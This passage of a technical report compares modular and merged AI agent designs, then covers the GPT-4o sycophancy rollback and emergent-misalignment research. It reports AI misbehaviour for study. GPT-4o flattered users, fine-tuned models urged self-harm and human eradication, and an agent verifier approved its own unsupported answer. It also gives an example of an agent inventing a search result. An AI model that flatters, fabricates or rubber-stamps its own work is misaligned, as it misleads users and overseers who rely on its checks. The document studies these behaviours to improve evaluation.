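These results are weak evidence about frontier models. GPT-4o, the strongest model in the AgentFlow comparison, came out in 2024, and OpenAI hadn't trained it for these tools. A much larger model trained end to end on long tasks may have less trouble combining planning, tool use and checking. Li and colleagues found that Flow-GRPO helped at both 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, but that range is too narrow to predict its effect at hundreds of billions.

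### The case for training only the planner

Li, Hu and Wang, of Tencent's WeChat, give two reasons to train a planner separately. If one model both gathers information and writes the answer, training it for both jobs can push its weights in opposite directions. If the only reward is for the final answer, training also penalises the searches that led to a badly written answer, even if those searches were exactly right.

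Their method, RLTR, therefore rewards the planner for gathering everything the question requires. A language model reads the record of tool calls and judges N times whether it is complete, and the main part of the reward is the share of positive verdicts:

R_comp = (1/N) Σᵢ γᵢ(τ)

Here τ is the sequence of actions and γᵢ is 1 for "complete" and 0 for "incomplete". Further terms penalise repeated or faulty tool calls.

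In one example, a user asks for the temperature difference between Beijing and Shanghai, and the agent looks up Beijing but makes up a figure for Shanghai. A judge that sees the final answer accepts it, while the completeness check flags the missing search. On 925 human-labelled runs, the completeness check matched the labels 74.6% of the time, compared with 65.3% for the answer judge.

With Qwen3-8B, the planner trained this way made a complete set of tool calls for 54.5% of the hard questions in WeChat's own test set, compared with 44.4% for a model trained end to end on final answers. This comparison favours RLTR because it measures what RLTR trains for. Final-answer accuracy on the public question set is a fairer test, and the agent with the RLTR planner scored 51.6% on it, compared with 45.2% for the end-to-end model.

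The planner's reward also helps with swapping because it does not depend on the summariser, the module that writes the answer. The planner therefore gains nothing by adapting to the summariser's quirks. Li, Hu and Wang claim that their planner works with "any LLM as a summarizer". Their design makes this plausible, but they tested only untrained Qwen3 models, which are from the same family as the planner. The planner can still adapt to the completeness checker, which may matter if an operator later changes the definition of a complete search.

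*Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) takes the opposite approach and deliberately fits the planner to one frozen executor. Part of the planner's reward depends on how much more often that executor succeeds with the planner's reasoning than without it. The planner should therefore suit that executor well, but it isn't rewarded for suiting any other.

### Exchanging models without retuning

Other agents have kept working after a change of model. Xu and Tai (*Meta-Agent*, 2026) describe a system that turns a task description into a team of agents, each with a defined input and output and its own acceptance criteria. Their main tests used GPT-4o-mini throughout. When they switched to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and changed nothing else, the average score over six benchmarks rose from 82.7 to 87.9, and no benchmark score fell.

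The result shows that the framework isn't tied to one model, but it is weaker evidence about swapping a single module. Xu and Tai replaced the model in every component at once, ran each test once, and gave no score for Claude working alone. They conclude that the generated workflows transfer between models. But Meta-Agent writes new workflows for each task, and the swap included the planner that writes them, so Claude was probably following workflows it had written itself.

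*Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2025) did vary the model module by module. Its method, LLMSelector, raised accuracy by 5% to 70% compared with using one model throughout. In one test, the first module had to find a task in a table of 200 entries and the second had to solve it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always found the right task but got the solution wrong, because it treated 10.9 as smaller than 10.11. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved the tasks correctly but often picked the wrong one. With Claude in the first module and Gemini in the second, every answer was right.

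The number of combinations grows too quickly to try them all. A debate system with six modules and ten candidate models has a million. LLMSelector improves one module at a time, so a full pass takes 60 trials per question. Chen and colleagues prove that this finds the best combination if, among other things, the ranking of models for one module doesn't depend on the models in the others, and improving one module never makes another perform worse. They acknowledge that real systems don't always meet these conditions. In *Fixes That Fail*, road-scene detectors got worse after another module was improved.

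They also found that choosing each module by the agent's final score can get stuck. If both modules in the table test are faulty, replacing only one may leave the final answer wrong, so a good replacement looks useless. LLMSelector avoids this by having a language model judge each module's output separately, which requires modules whose outputs can be inspected.

The models in Meta-Agent and LLMSelector were not trained with their partners. Even without such training, a harness can fit one model too closely, as the builders of coding agents reported. *VERSE* (2026) describes an optimiser that rewrites an agent's harness to suit the model inside it. When the researchers moved ten harnesses for software tasks unchanged from a small model to new models, the average benefit fell to almost zero. The harness that *VERSE* itself had evolved for command-line tasks didn't transfer either, because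 it contained fixes for the small model's mistakes.

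## Chain-of-Agents: several roles distilled into one model

AgentFlow's developers trained one module and froze the rest, whereas *Chain-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trains a single model to play every role. The team, at the Chinese phone maker OPPO, ran an existing multi-agent system on thousands of tasks, recorded what each agent wrote, and trained one model to reproduce the records. Training a model to reproduce the behaviour of another model or system is called distillation. The team then improved the model with reinforcement learning and called it an Agent Foundation Model (AFM). Google Research uses the name Chain-of-Agents for an unrelated method, in which worker agents read successive parts of a long text and a manager agent combines their findings.

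### Seven roles in one stream of text

The AFM design has four reasoning roles and three tool roles.

| Role | Job |
|---|---|
| Thinking | Decides which role comes next and keeps track of the solution |
| Plan | Splits the request into steps |
| Reflection | Criticises the work so far and resolves inconsistencies |
| Verification | Judges whether the reasoning and answer hold up |
| Search | Writes queries for a search engine |
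| Crawl | Opens web pages and extracts their content |
| Code | Writes Python programs and runs them |

Plan is the planner, Reflection is the critic and Verification is the verifier. The model switches between them by writing labels that open and close each passage, such as a plan. In the paper's notation, the model draws its next role φₜ from a probability distribution P(φ | Sₜ), where Sₜ is the state of the run so far. The same weights produce both the choice of role and the text that follows. Ordinary code handles only the tool calls, running the search or program and adding the result to the text.

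In AgentFlow, code called the verifier after every turn and acted on its verdict. An AFM model decides when to check. One of the published prompts instructs it to propose an answer, score it, and plan again if the score is below 3. A modular agent could enforce that threshold with one line of code, but an AFM model may or may not follow the instruction.

### Which runs the model learns from

The recorded system was OAgents, an open-source team of agents. Whenever one of its agents acted, the researchers saved the state beforehand, which agent it was, and what it produced. They then filtered the runs in four stages:

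1. They dropped runs with fewer than five interactions, because the tasks were too easy.
2. They dropped runs with wrong answers, redundant tool inputs or ignored instructions. A language model judged answers to search questions, tests judged code, and mathematical answers had to match the known solution.
3. They kept fewer of the runs that contained no reflection, and none at all for code and mathematics.
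4. For search and factual questions, they included extra copies of runs in which the verifier first gave a low score and the agent then found the right answer.

This left 16,433 runs for web and factual questions, and a larger set for code and mathematics. Training on them minimises

L = −Σ log π_θ(τₜ | τ_<t, q)

where q is the question, τₜ is the next piece of text in the run and τ_<t is everything before it. The sum leaves out text returned by tools, so the model learns to write queries but not to invent search results. Plans, criticisms and verdicts all count towards the same sum.

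The filters keep only runs that end in a correct answer, so the training data contains no run in which the verifier wrongly accepted an answer and none that rightly ended without one. It does contain rejections, but they are always followed by success. The model could learn from this to accept an answer once a run has gone on long enough. That is an inference from the filters, and the paper doesn't test it.

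Other distillation methods have similar filters. According to *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (2026), they usually keep only the teacher's successful runs. *AgentArk* (2026) also distils several agents into one model, and its first filter checks only the final answer against the known solution, so a lucky guess passes.

For the second stage of training, the researchers selected web questions that required tools, discarding any that a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model could answer from memory in more than 30% of 32 attempts. As in AgentFlow, the model being trained made eight attempts at each question and earned a reward of 1 or 0 for each final answer. For code and mathematics, the reward also required correctly formatted code.

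### Accuracy and cost

The table compares the largest AFM model, built on Qwen2.5-32B, with other systems on three benchmarks. BrowseComp questions require finding facts that are hard to find online, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) consists of expert-level academic questions. WebSailor is a single model trained from the same Qwen model to alternate between thought and tool use. Scores are percentages of correct answers.

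| System | GAIA | BrowseComp | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, no tools | 6.8 | 0.6 | 5.4 |
| WebSailor | 53.2 | 10.5 | – |
| AFM, imitation only | 50.5 | 10.0 | 16.3 |
| AFM, after reinforcement learning | 55.3 | 11.1 | 18.0 |
| OAgents with GPT-4.1 | 58.3 | 13.7 | 20.2 |
| OpenAI's deep research | 67.4 | 51.5 | 26.6 |

The distilled model came close to the system it learned from but didn't match it on any of the three. The GAIA test had 103 questions, so AFM's 55.3% is 57 correct answers and OAgents' 58.3% is 60. AFM's lead over WebSailor is only about two questions. WebSailor also learned from different data, so the comparison doesn't show whether the extra roles helped.

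Reinforcement learning helped more in mathematics. Across five sets of competition problems, the average score rose from 36.6% for the original coding version of Qwen to 60.0% after imitation and 78.0% after reinforcement learning. The best competing model of the same size, ReTool, averaged 74.4%.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, AFM scored 40.8% on GAIA, while AgentFlow's trained planner and frozen modules of the same size reached 33.1%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of merging the roles into one model, because the two agents also had different tools and training questions. In addition, AFM used a separate, larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, to read each web page and write the summary that AFM sees.

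AFM used 84.6% fewer tokens (pieces of text the model reads or writes) than OAgents on ten randomly chosen GAIA tasks, averaging 24,047 compared with 156,400. Ten tasks are little evidence for so large a saving. *Chain-of-Agents* attributes it partly to eliminating messages between separate agents. These figures exclude training. Reinforcement learning alone took 120 steps for the 32B coding model, with 256 problems per step and eight attempts at each problem, or about 246,000 attempts in total. A firm that runs many similar tasks could soon recover the cost of training, but one that changes its tasks or rules every month might not.

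### What an operator can still see and change

The role labels stay in the text, so an operator can read the plan, the criticism and the verdict, and could count how often the model rejects its own answers. Distilled models don't always write out this much. *TURA* (2025) describes a search agent that learns from written reasoning but doesn't produce it in use, which makes the agent faster and cheaper.

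A passage labelled as verification may verify little. In one published GAIA run, the question is which architects designed a Chicago landmark. The model's reasoning before the verdict begins by stating that the user wants to know why the answer received a score of 4, although no score has yet appeared, and then justifies that score. The search results did support the answer, but the check seems to have started from its conclusion.

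A BrowseComp run is more worrying. The task was to find the date of an anonymous teenager's first blog post and the name of someone who reviewed a film mentioned in it. Seven searches found nothing useful. The eighth found a dataset page, probably a copy of test questions, that repeated the question almost word for word. The summary of that page gave a date and a reviewer but no link to the post or the review, and the model never identified the film. The model still gave its answer 4 points and labeled that a perfect score.

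According to *DeepPresenter* (2026), which describes an agent that makes slide presentations, an agent that judges its work in the same context that produced it tends to justify flawed output. When generating training runs, the researchers therefore used a separate critic that saw the slides and the inspection results but not the rest of the run.

The AFM operator has no such critic to replace. The planner and verifier have no weights of their own, and the scaffold makes no separate verification call that the operator could redirect to another model. OPPO has released the weights, data and code, so the operator could stop the model when it opens a verification passage and insert another model's verdict. *Chain-of-Agents* doesn't test this, and the model might ignore the inserted verdict. *DeepPresenter* had to discard runs in which the agent didn't act on the critic's comments, even though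 those comments were part of the design.

The operator can still swap parts outside the weights, such as the search engine, the Python sandbox or the 72B page summariser. In the BrowseComp run, the summariser may have invented the date and the reviewer. An operator could test that by giving the summariser the same page again, without running AFM.

An operator can also add a new verifier after the whole agent. The researchers let AFM attempt each task three times and had Qwen2.5-72B choose the best attempt. The last column of the table gives the share of tasks on which at least one of the three attempts was right, the score a perfect selector would achieve. WebWalker tests navigation through websites.

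| Benchmark | One attempt | Qwen selects from three | At least one of three right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 55.3 | 57.3 | 69.9 |
| WebWalker | 63.0 | 64.7 | 78.7 |
| BrowseComp | 11.1 | 11.3 | 19.2 |
| HLE | 18.0 | 23.0 | 33.2 |

On GAIA, the selector gained 2 of the 14.6 points available. A better selector could raise the score considerably without any change to AFM. However, it would choose among finished answers, so it couldn't make the agent check a doubtful source halfway through a run.

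Whether an operator can add a new tool depends on how the model was trained. The coding model had only used Python, yet it called a web search tool correctly once the prompt described it. The web model usually failed with Python because it didn't reproduce the required punctuation exactly. The researchers give no success rates, but they suggest that the coding model did better because it was trained to follow strict formatting.

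### Entanglement in shared weights

The model's developer can try to improve its verification by further training, but this can also change its planning because the same weights do both.

Let θ be the shared weights, L_plan the error on planning passages and L_verify the error on verification passages. In AFM's imitation stage, these are two parts of one sum, which the labels would allow a developer to separate. The gradient ∇L lists how fast an error rises as each weight increases. A training step of size η on verification alone changes the weights to

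θ′ = θ − η∇L_verify

For a small step, the planning error then changes by

L_plan(θ′) − L_plan(θ) ≈ −η⟨∇L_plan, ∇L_verify⟩

The angle brackets mean multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding the results. If the sum is negative, improving verification makes planning worse.

Suppose the model has just two weights, with ∇L_plan = (1, −2), ∇L_verify = (2, 1.5) and η = 0.1. The step lowers the verifying error by about 0.1 × (2² + 1.5²) = 0.625. The dot product of the gradients is 1 × 2 + (−2) × 1.5 = −1, so the planning error rises by about 0.1. The change to the first weight lowers the planning error by 0.2, but the change to the second raises it by 0.3.

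With separate weights, the planner's error doesn't depend on the verifier's weights, so the product is zero. The planner may still act differently after the update because it receives different feedback, but reinstalling the old verifier would undo that, since the planner's weights never changed.

Sharing weights can also help. If the planning gradient were (1, 2), the product would be 5, and the same step would lower the planning error by 0.5. This is plausible for related skills. A model that learns to notice a hotel booked for the wrong night may also make that mistake less often when planning. If the planner had its own weights, training the verifier would not improve it, and it would have to be trained separately.

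A developer who has good data for both functions can reduce the conflict. Training on both errors at once, with the original gradients, lowers the planning error by about 0.4 and the verifying error by about 0.525. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes removing the part of one gradient that opposes the other. In the example, this changes the verifying step from (2, 1.5) to (2.2, 1.1), which still lowers the verifying error by about 0.605 and leaves the planning error unchanged to a first approximation.

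Both remedies require a separate measure of planning. An outcome reward doesn't supply one, so the developer can't tell which part of an update came from planning and which from checking. The formula also covers only one small step. Over thousands of steps the side effects may add up or cancel out, and *Chain-of-Agents* doesn't measure them. The calculation shows that shared weights allow interference, but measuring its size in a real model requires tests.

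### The case for training everything together

People who favour merging accept the loss of separate parts because they doubt that engineers can divide the work well. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave the best-known version of this argument in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision repeatedly built their own understanding of the problem into their systems. This helped at first, but progress later stalled, and general methods that used growing computing power overtook the handcrafted ones. A fixed sequence of planning, criticism and verification is also a human idea of how to solve problems, so on this view training will eventually find something better.

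Sutton's essay is weaker as an argument against verifiers. He names two methods that benefit from more computing power, learning and search. A separate verifier supports search by letting an agent try many answers and keep one that passes, as GPT-4 did in experiments by Stechly and colleagues.

The essayist Gwern Branwen gave a different reason in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), a response to the proposal that people could stay safe by building AI that only gives information and leaves decisions to them. He argued that agents would win commercially, since waiting for a person is slow and expensive. He also argued that they would be more intelligent, because looking at something, thinking for longer and collecting data are all actions, and a system can learn to choose them well. By the same reasoning, a merged model can learn when checking is worthwhile, whereas AgentFlow checks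 after every turn. Gwern was warning that the safer design may lose out, so his argument is no reason to expect that the winning design will be easy to correct.

OpenAI launched deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes long reports, in February 2025, after training it end to end on difficult browsing and reasoning tasks. In an interview that month on *Training Data*, a podcast by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, OpenAI's Josh Tobin argued that the designer of a fixed workflow can't foresee every situation the agent will meet, and that training the model directly for the desired result works better. Deep research's 51.5% on BrowseComp, shown in the earlier table, supports his argument, since OAgents, which follows a designed workflow, scored 13.7%.

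Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, reported in *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) that end-to-end reinforcement learning raised its agent's score on HLE from 8.6% to 26.9%. The agent took an average of 23 reasoning steps per task and explored more than 200 web addresses. Moonshot objected to multi-agent workflows because they depend on particular model versions and need manual revision whenever the model or its environment changes. The builders of coding agents interviewed by Lyu and colleagues made the same complaint about maintenance. Moonshot also considered imitation a poor substitute because good demonstrations of long tasks are hard to produce.

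These results are good evidence that training on outcomes works, but weaker evidence that the roles have to share weights. Moonshot compared its model before and after training, but not with a modular agent that had received equal training. AFM, also a single model trained end to end, scored 11.1% on BrowseComp while deep research scored 51.5%, so the underlying model and the training data evidently matter much more here than whether the roles are merged. Li, Lin and colleagues also criticize multi-agent systems for being unable to learn from data, but two months later AgentFlow's planner learned from data inside a modular agent.

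A stronger argument for merging the roles is that nobody has to define what passes between them. A planner that sends its verifier a short summary may leave out a detail the verifier needs. In AFM, the model writes its verification after the entire run and can refer back to any part of it. The BrowseComp run shows the drawback, because the same context also included the model's confidence in a bad source.

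### Lessons kept outside the weights

An agent can also learn from experience without retraining its model. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses*, describe an agent as

A = (M, R, H)

M is the model or models. R is the set of reusable artifacts the agent can look up, such as memories, instructions and small programs. H is the harness, which includes the rules for checking, retrying and recovering from errors. Knowledge from one agent's runs can persist in any of the three.

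The survey describes a coding agent adapting a program to a new version of a library. The agent replaces an outdated function everywhere, and a targeted test passes, but the full test suite fails because something else has broken. The agent undoes the change, makes a smaller one and runs all the tests again. The lesson is to prefer local repairs and run every test before finishing. A developer could put this lesson in M by training a model on the run. An operator could instead put it in R by saving it as a written note, or in H by having the harness reject any repair that hasn't passed the full test suite.

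The operator can read, edit or delete the note, but the model may overlook it. The rule in the harness is harder to evade, though it covers only what the tests cover. Training needs no note in the prompt and may help with related tasks, but removing the lesson later would require changing the weights again.

Written memories can also draw on failures, which AFM's filters discard. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes methods that extract planning advice from successful and failed runs. In *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026), a language model compares four runs by two agents, picks the best and proposes one to three pieces of advice. It picks a best run even if all four failed, so the advice needs checking against the task's rules and the observed results before the agent relies on it. If bad advice still gets through, the operator can delete it without retraining the model.

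A lesson kept outside the weights may not suit the next model, as the *VERSE* experiments showed for harnesses. Luo and colleagues therefore define competence as a property of the complete agent, for a given set of tasks and a given budget. An operator who moves notes or rules to a new model still has to rerun the whole agent to find out whether they help.

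## GPT-4o in April 2025: an update withdrawn as a whole

A behavior trained into a model's weights is hard to remove on its own, as OpenAI found in April 2025. An update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, had led the model to flatter its users. OpenAI removed the flattery by restoring an earlier version of the whole model, which also undid the update's improvements.

GPT-4o was a chat model, not an agent with a planner and a verifier. The case is relevant to agents because GPT-4o's conversational style, mathematics and coding all depended on the same weights, as planning and checking do in an AFM model.

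### The changes in the update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company tests many small changes separately, combines them into one model and then evaluates that model for launch. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, among others. In its release notes, OpenAI promised better timing in saving memories, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and more proactive conversation.

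OpenAI trains such models partly by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, which score a response for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to give a thumbs-up to responses that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that changes that had each looked beneficial may together have weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

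An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose the main signal favours an honest reply over a flattering one by 30 points. The new feedback signal favours the flattering reply by 25 points, and another change favours it by 20. With either change alone, the honest reply still wins, by 5 or 10 points, so testing the changes separately would reveal no problem. With both, the flattering reply wins by 15.

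Neither of OpenAI's two post-mortems reports results from leaving out one change at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, interviewed more than 40 current and former employees and report that OpenAI's internal review reached much the same conclusion. If so, one of the rewards directly encouraged the flattery, so it was not really a side effect that spread from some unrelated skill. The shared weights mattered more when OpenAI tried to undo the flattery.

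### What the tests missed

OpenAI's standard evaluations of the combined model, which cover mathematics, coding and chat, generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new version and their reactions are compared with everyone else's. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, those users preferred the new responses and were more likely to come back daily. If users like being flattered, such a test can make flattery look like an improvement.

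Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was, but in both, OpenAI launched the update because the metrics were good. It had no launch test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed an evaluation for it in 2022.

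### A new prompt, then the old weights

OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, and users complained right away. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation. Software developer Simon Willison (2025) published a comparison of the two versions, which shows that OpenAI replaced an instruction to match the user's "vibe" with one to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI later confirmed that the old wording had not caused the sycophancy, although it had looked like an obvious cause. Other observers reported that the "vibe" phrase had been in the prompt for much longer.

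OpenAI says the new prompt reduced much of the harm, but gives no measurements. The prompt was a stopgap, and OpenAI began restoring the previous weights the next day. A likely reason appears in The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), which quotes former Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin as suggesting that prompting alone can't easily remove sycophancy once training has put it into the weights. A prompt can discourage lavish praise, but the model may still go along too readily with a user's bad idea.

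Restoring the old weights took about 24 hours, but that version, released in late March, was sycophantic too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to go back further and lose the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI could only choose between complete versions, each with a different mix of skills and faults.

### The options for outside operators

Operators who build products on OpenAI's models access them through an API. The Decoder reported that one model name in the API, chatgpt-4o-latest, always pointed to the newest ChatGPT model, so operators who used that name would receive updates automatically. OpenAI's release notes confirm that the March version reached the API under this name, but the April 25 entry doesn't mention the API, so it is unclear how many operators ran the faulty version.

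An operator could add an instruction against flattery, as OpenAI had, or switch to a model that changed less often. The Decoder named GPT-4.1 as the steadier option. But the operator couldn't remove the effect of the feedback signal, or combine the April update's problem-solving with an older conversational style.

A model that has learned to please people might also approve too many plans, which gave operators who used GPT-4o to check plans another reason to worry. The post-mortems contain no evidence on whether this happened.

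### Insecure code and unrelated answers

The GPT-4o update changed many things at once, so it can't show whether a narrow change in training spreads to unrelated behaviour. Jan Betley and colleagues tested this in 2025, and *Nature* published their work in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, training the finished model further on a small dataset of 6,000 requests for Python code, with answers that contained security flaws.

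The fine-tuned model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated eradicating humanity. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes two controls, one model that learned from secure code and another that learned from insecure code presented with an educational reason. Neither became broadly misaligned. The second control suggests that learning to write flawed code is not enough to cause broad misalignment, and that the apparent intention behind the code also matters.

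The size of the effect depends heavily on which questions are asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original study found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions chosen because they had produced interesting behaviour, but 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained one copy of each model on secure code and another on insecure code, then had a language model score the answers from 0 to 10 for alignment. The table shows how many points lower the insecure-code copy of each open model scored in two training runs.

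| Model | Size (billions of weights) | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |
| Seven others | 4–120 | No consistent or significant effect | No consistent or significant effect |

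The gap for GPT-4o was 2.38 points. Only two of the 12 open models, both very large, were significantly worse in both runs. Across all the models, the correlation between model size and the strength of the effect was 0.67.

Domingues and colleagues found no clear link with size. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. If r is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards, their measure of the shift is

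Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A value of 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. For example, a rise from 20% to 60% gives 0.5. The average shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B, 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Ministral also lost almost seven percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its shift may reflect general damage. The two studies used different models, data and questions, and neither ran each experiment more than twice, so model size is not yet a reliable guide to which models are at risk.

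Training a model on bad advice causes broad misalignment more readily than training it on bad code. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became significantly misaligned, although many of the test questions, like the training data, concerned safety and harm. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that 27% of answers to unrelated prompts were misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, 35% after bad financial advice and 27% after bad sports advice.

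### Why a narrow lesson spreads

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features, some of which have a recognisable meaning. One feature, most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, became more active after training on bad code or bad advice. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature in the ordinary GPT-4o made the model give misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models reduced misalignment.

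Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters from the text it first trains on. Fine-tuning that rewards insecure code would then strengthen a malicious character, because this makes such code more likely, and would also bring out the character's other habits. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. They made aligned models misbehave up to 62% of the time by strengthening single features, and linked the features to web pages about villains and domination.

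That explains how a lesson can spread, but not why training doesn't find a narrower solution. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises other work arguing that the broad solution is more stable and fits the training data better. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different training schedules and found no strong case of a model that fitted the data equally well but stayed better aligned. Domingues and colleagues consider the cause unsettled because each competing explanation rests on different models, data and training methods.

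A small amount of further training can reverse most of the broad damage caused by an earlier round. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o that had learned insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, after which only 0.1% of its answers on their main test were misaligned. Training on correct health advice instead left 0.5% misaligned. On a wider set of tests, however, some bad behaviours had not fully returned to their original level after longer training. Further training also produces new weights, which need to be tested again.

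### Changes that stayed narrow

Training on insecure code didn't make most of the open models in Schreiber and Goldstein's study consistently misaligned. In the affected models, misalignment usually appeared late. The researchers saved copies during training and found that, on average, a model had learned 93% of the coding task before its alignment score fell significantly. In five of seven affected runs, an engineer could have stopped training before misalignment appeared and kept at least 90% of the new skill.

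OpenAI doesn't give customers such intermediate copies of GPT-4o, so the researchers lowered the learning rate instead, which makes each training step smaller. At 3% of the default rate, the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the task and showed 76.5% less misalignment.

Stopping training early can miss damage that the engineer isn't measuring. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the model's answers to alignment questions showed no significant harm up to step 36, when it had learned 98.5% of the task. But its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, had already worsened around step 3, when it had learned 6% of the task. When the task was giving reckless medical advice, stopping early never both prevented misalignment and kept 90% of the skill, probably because the task was so close to the harm.

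Qwen3.8-27B is the clearest case of a change that didn't spread. Across 13 datasets, its rate of misaligned behaviour rose only from 13.5% to 13.7%. But Domingues and colleagues suspect that their training method had little effect on this model. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. In 48 of Qwen3.8's 64 layers, the model's unusual design kept the added weights from reaching the parts that combine information from different words.

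An engineer can delete the weights that LoRA adds and get the original model back exactly, much as an operator can uninstall a module. But while those weights are in use, even a small number of them can affect behaviour broadly. Researchers have produced emergent misalignment with the smallest possible LoRA addition.

### Confining a function to part of the network

A developer can also plan for removal before training. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes a method that controls which part of a network learns from which data. In its simplest form, a training step on data d changes the weights to

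θ′ = θ − η m(d) ⊙ ∇L(d)

This is an ordinary training step plus a mask, m(d), which has a 1 for every weight that this data may change and a 0 for every other weight. The symbol ⊙ multiplies matching entries. If a developer lets all the data about a dangerous subject change only the weights in one reserved region, deleting that region after training should remove most of what the model learned about the subject.

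One demonstration of the method uses a network for images of handwritten digits, in which each half of the internal representation holds different features. Others try to remove harmful abilities from language models without damaging their other abilities. The digit network is tiny compared with frontier models, and neither kind of experiment replaces a planner or verifier inside an agent.

The developer has to decide which data belongs to the function and reserve a region large enough to learn it. Training must also prepare the model for the deletion, so that its other abilities suffer as little as possible. *Gradient Routing* compares choosing the routes to choosing a network's architecture, which developers do largely by trial and error for each problem. Finding good routes therefore involves failed training runs, which are expensive for a large model.

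The mask controls where the network stores what it learns, but not which other functions come to rely on it. If a developer trains verification only in a reserved region, the planner could still learn to use signals from that region, and deleting it would then make the plans worse. An operator could also replace the verifier only if the developer had set up the region during training, and would then have to train a new one that works with the rest of the network.

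### Testing the whole model again

The evidence supports the claim that a change to shared weights may alter something else, and that nobody can yet reliably predict what. It does not support Google's stronger principle that changing anything changes everything. Many models stayed aligned after training on insecure code, and the models that Domingues and colleagues trained on harmless answers to the same prompts hardly shifted.

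Developers therefore need regression testing, running the same tests on the old and new versions to find what has become worse, and one overall score is not enough. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical misalignment rates on the eight questions from the original study, and in 68% of pairs the models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of behaviour. The models trained on insecure code averaged zero on those eight questions, even though discrimination had shifted by 0.18.

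Thorough testing requires many test cases. Suppose an update raises the share of faulty plans that an agent's verifier accepts from 5% to 8%. A tester needs about 1,050 faulty plans per version to have an 80% chance of detecting this increase at the usual 5% significance level. Testing both versions on the same plans can reduce that number, but planning, tool use and every other function need separate tests.

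After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, and acknowledged that its evaluations won't catch everything. Operators can't see which changes went into an update, but they can run their own set of tasks on each new version and stay on a fixed version until the results are good enough.

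Separate weights reduce this work, because replacing only the verifier can't degrade the planner's ability to plan. The operator still has to test the new verifier and how it works with the planner.

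## DeepSeekMath-V2: a verifier taught to the model it checks

An operator does not need a separate verifier if the model can reliably judge its own work. DeepSeek has made the strongest attempt so far to train such a model, for mathematical proofs. Stechly and colleagues relied on prompts alone when they had GPT-4 check its own answers. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach one model both to write proofs and to find the faults in them.

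Outcome rewards work poorly for proofs because many proofs have no final answer to compare with a known solution, and a model can reach a correct number through bad logic. Shao and colleagues report that models trained only on final answers often accept proofs that contain obvious flaws.

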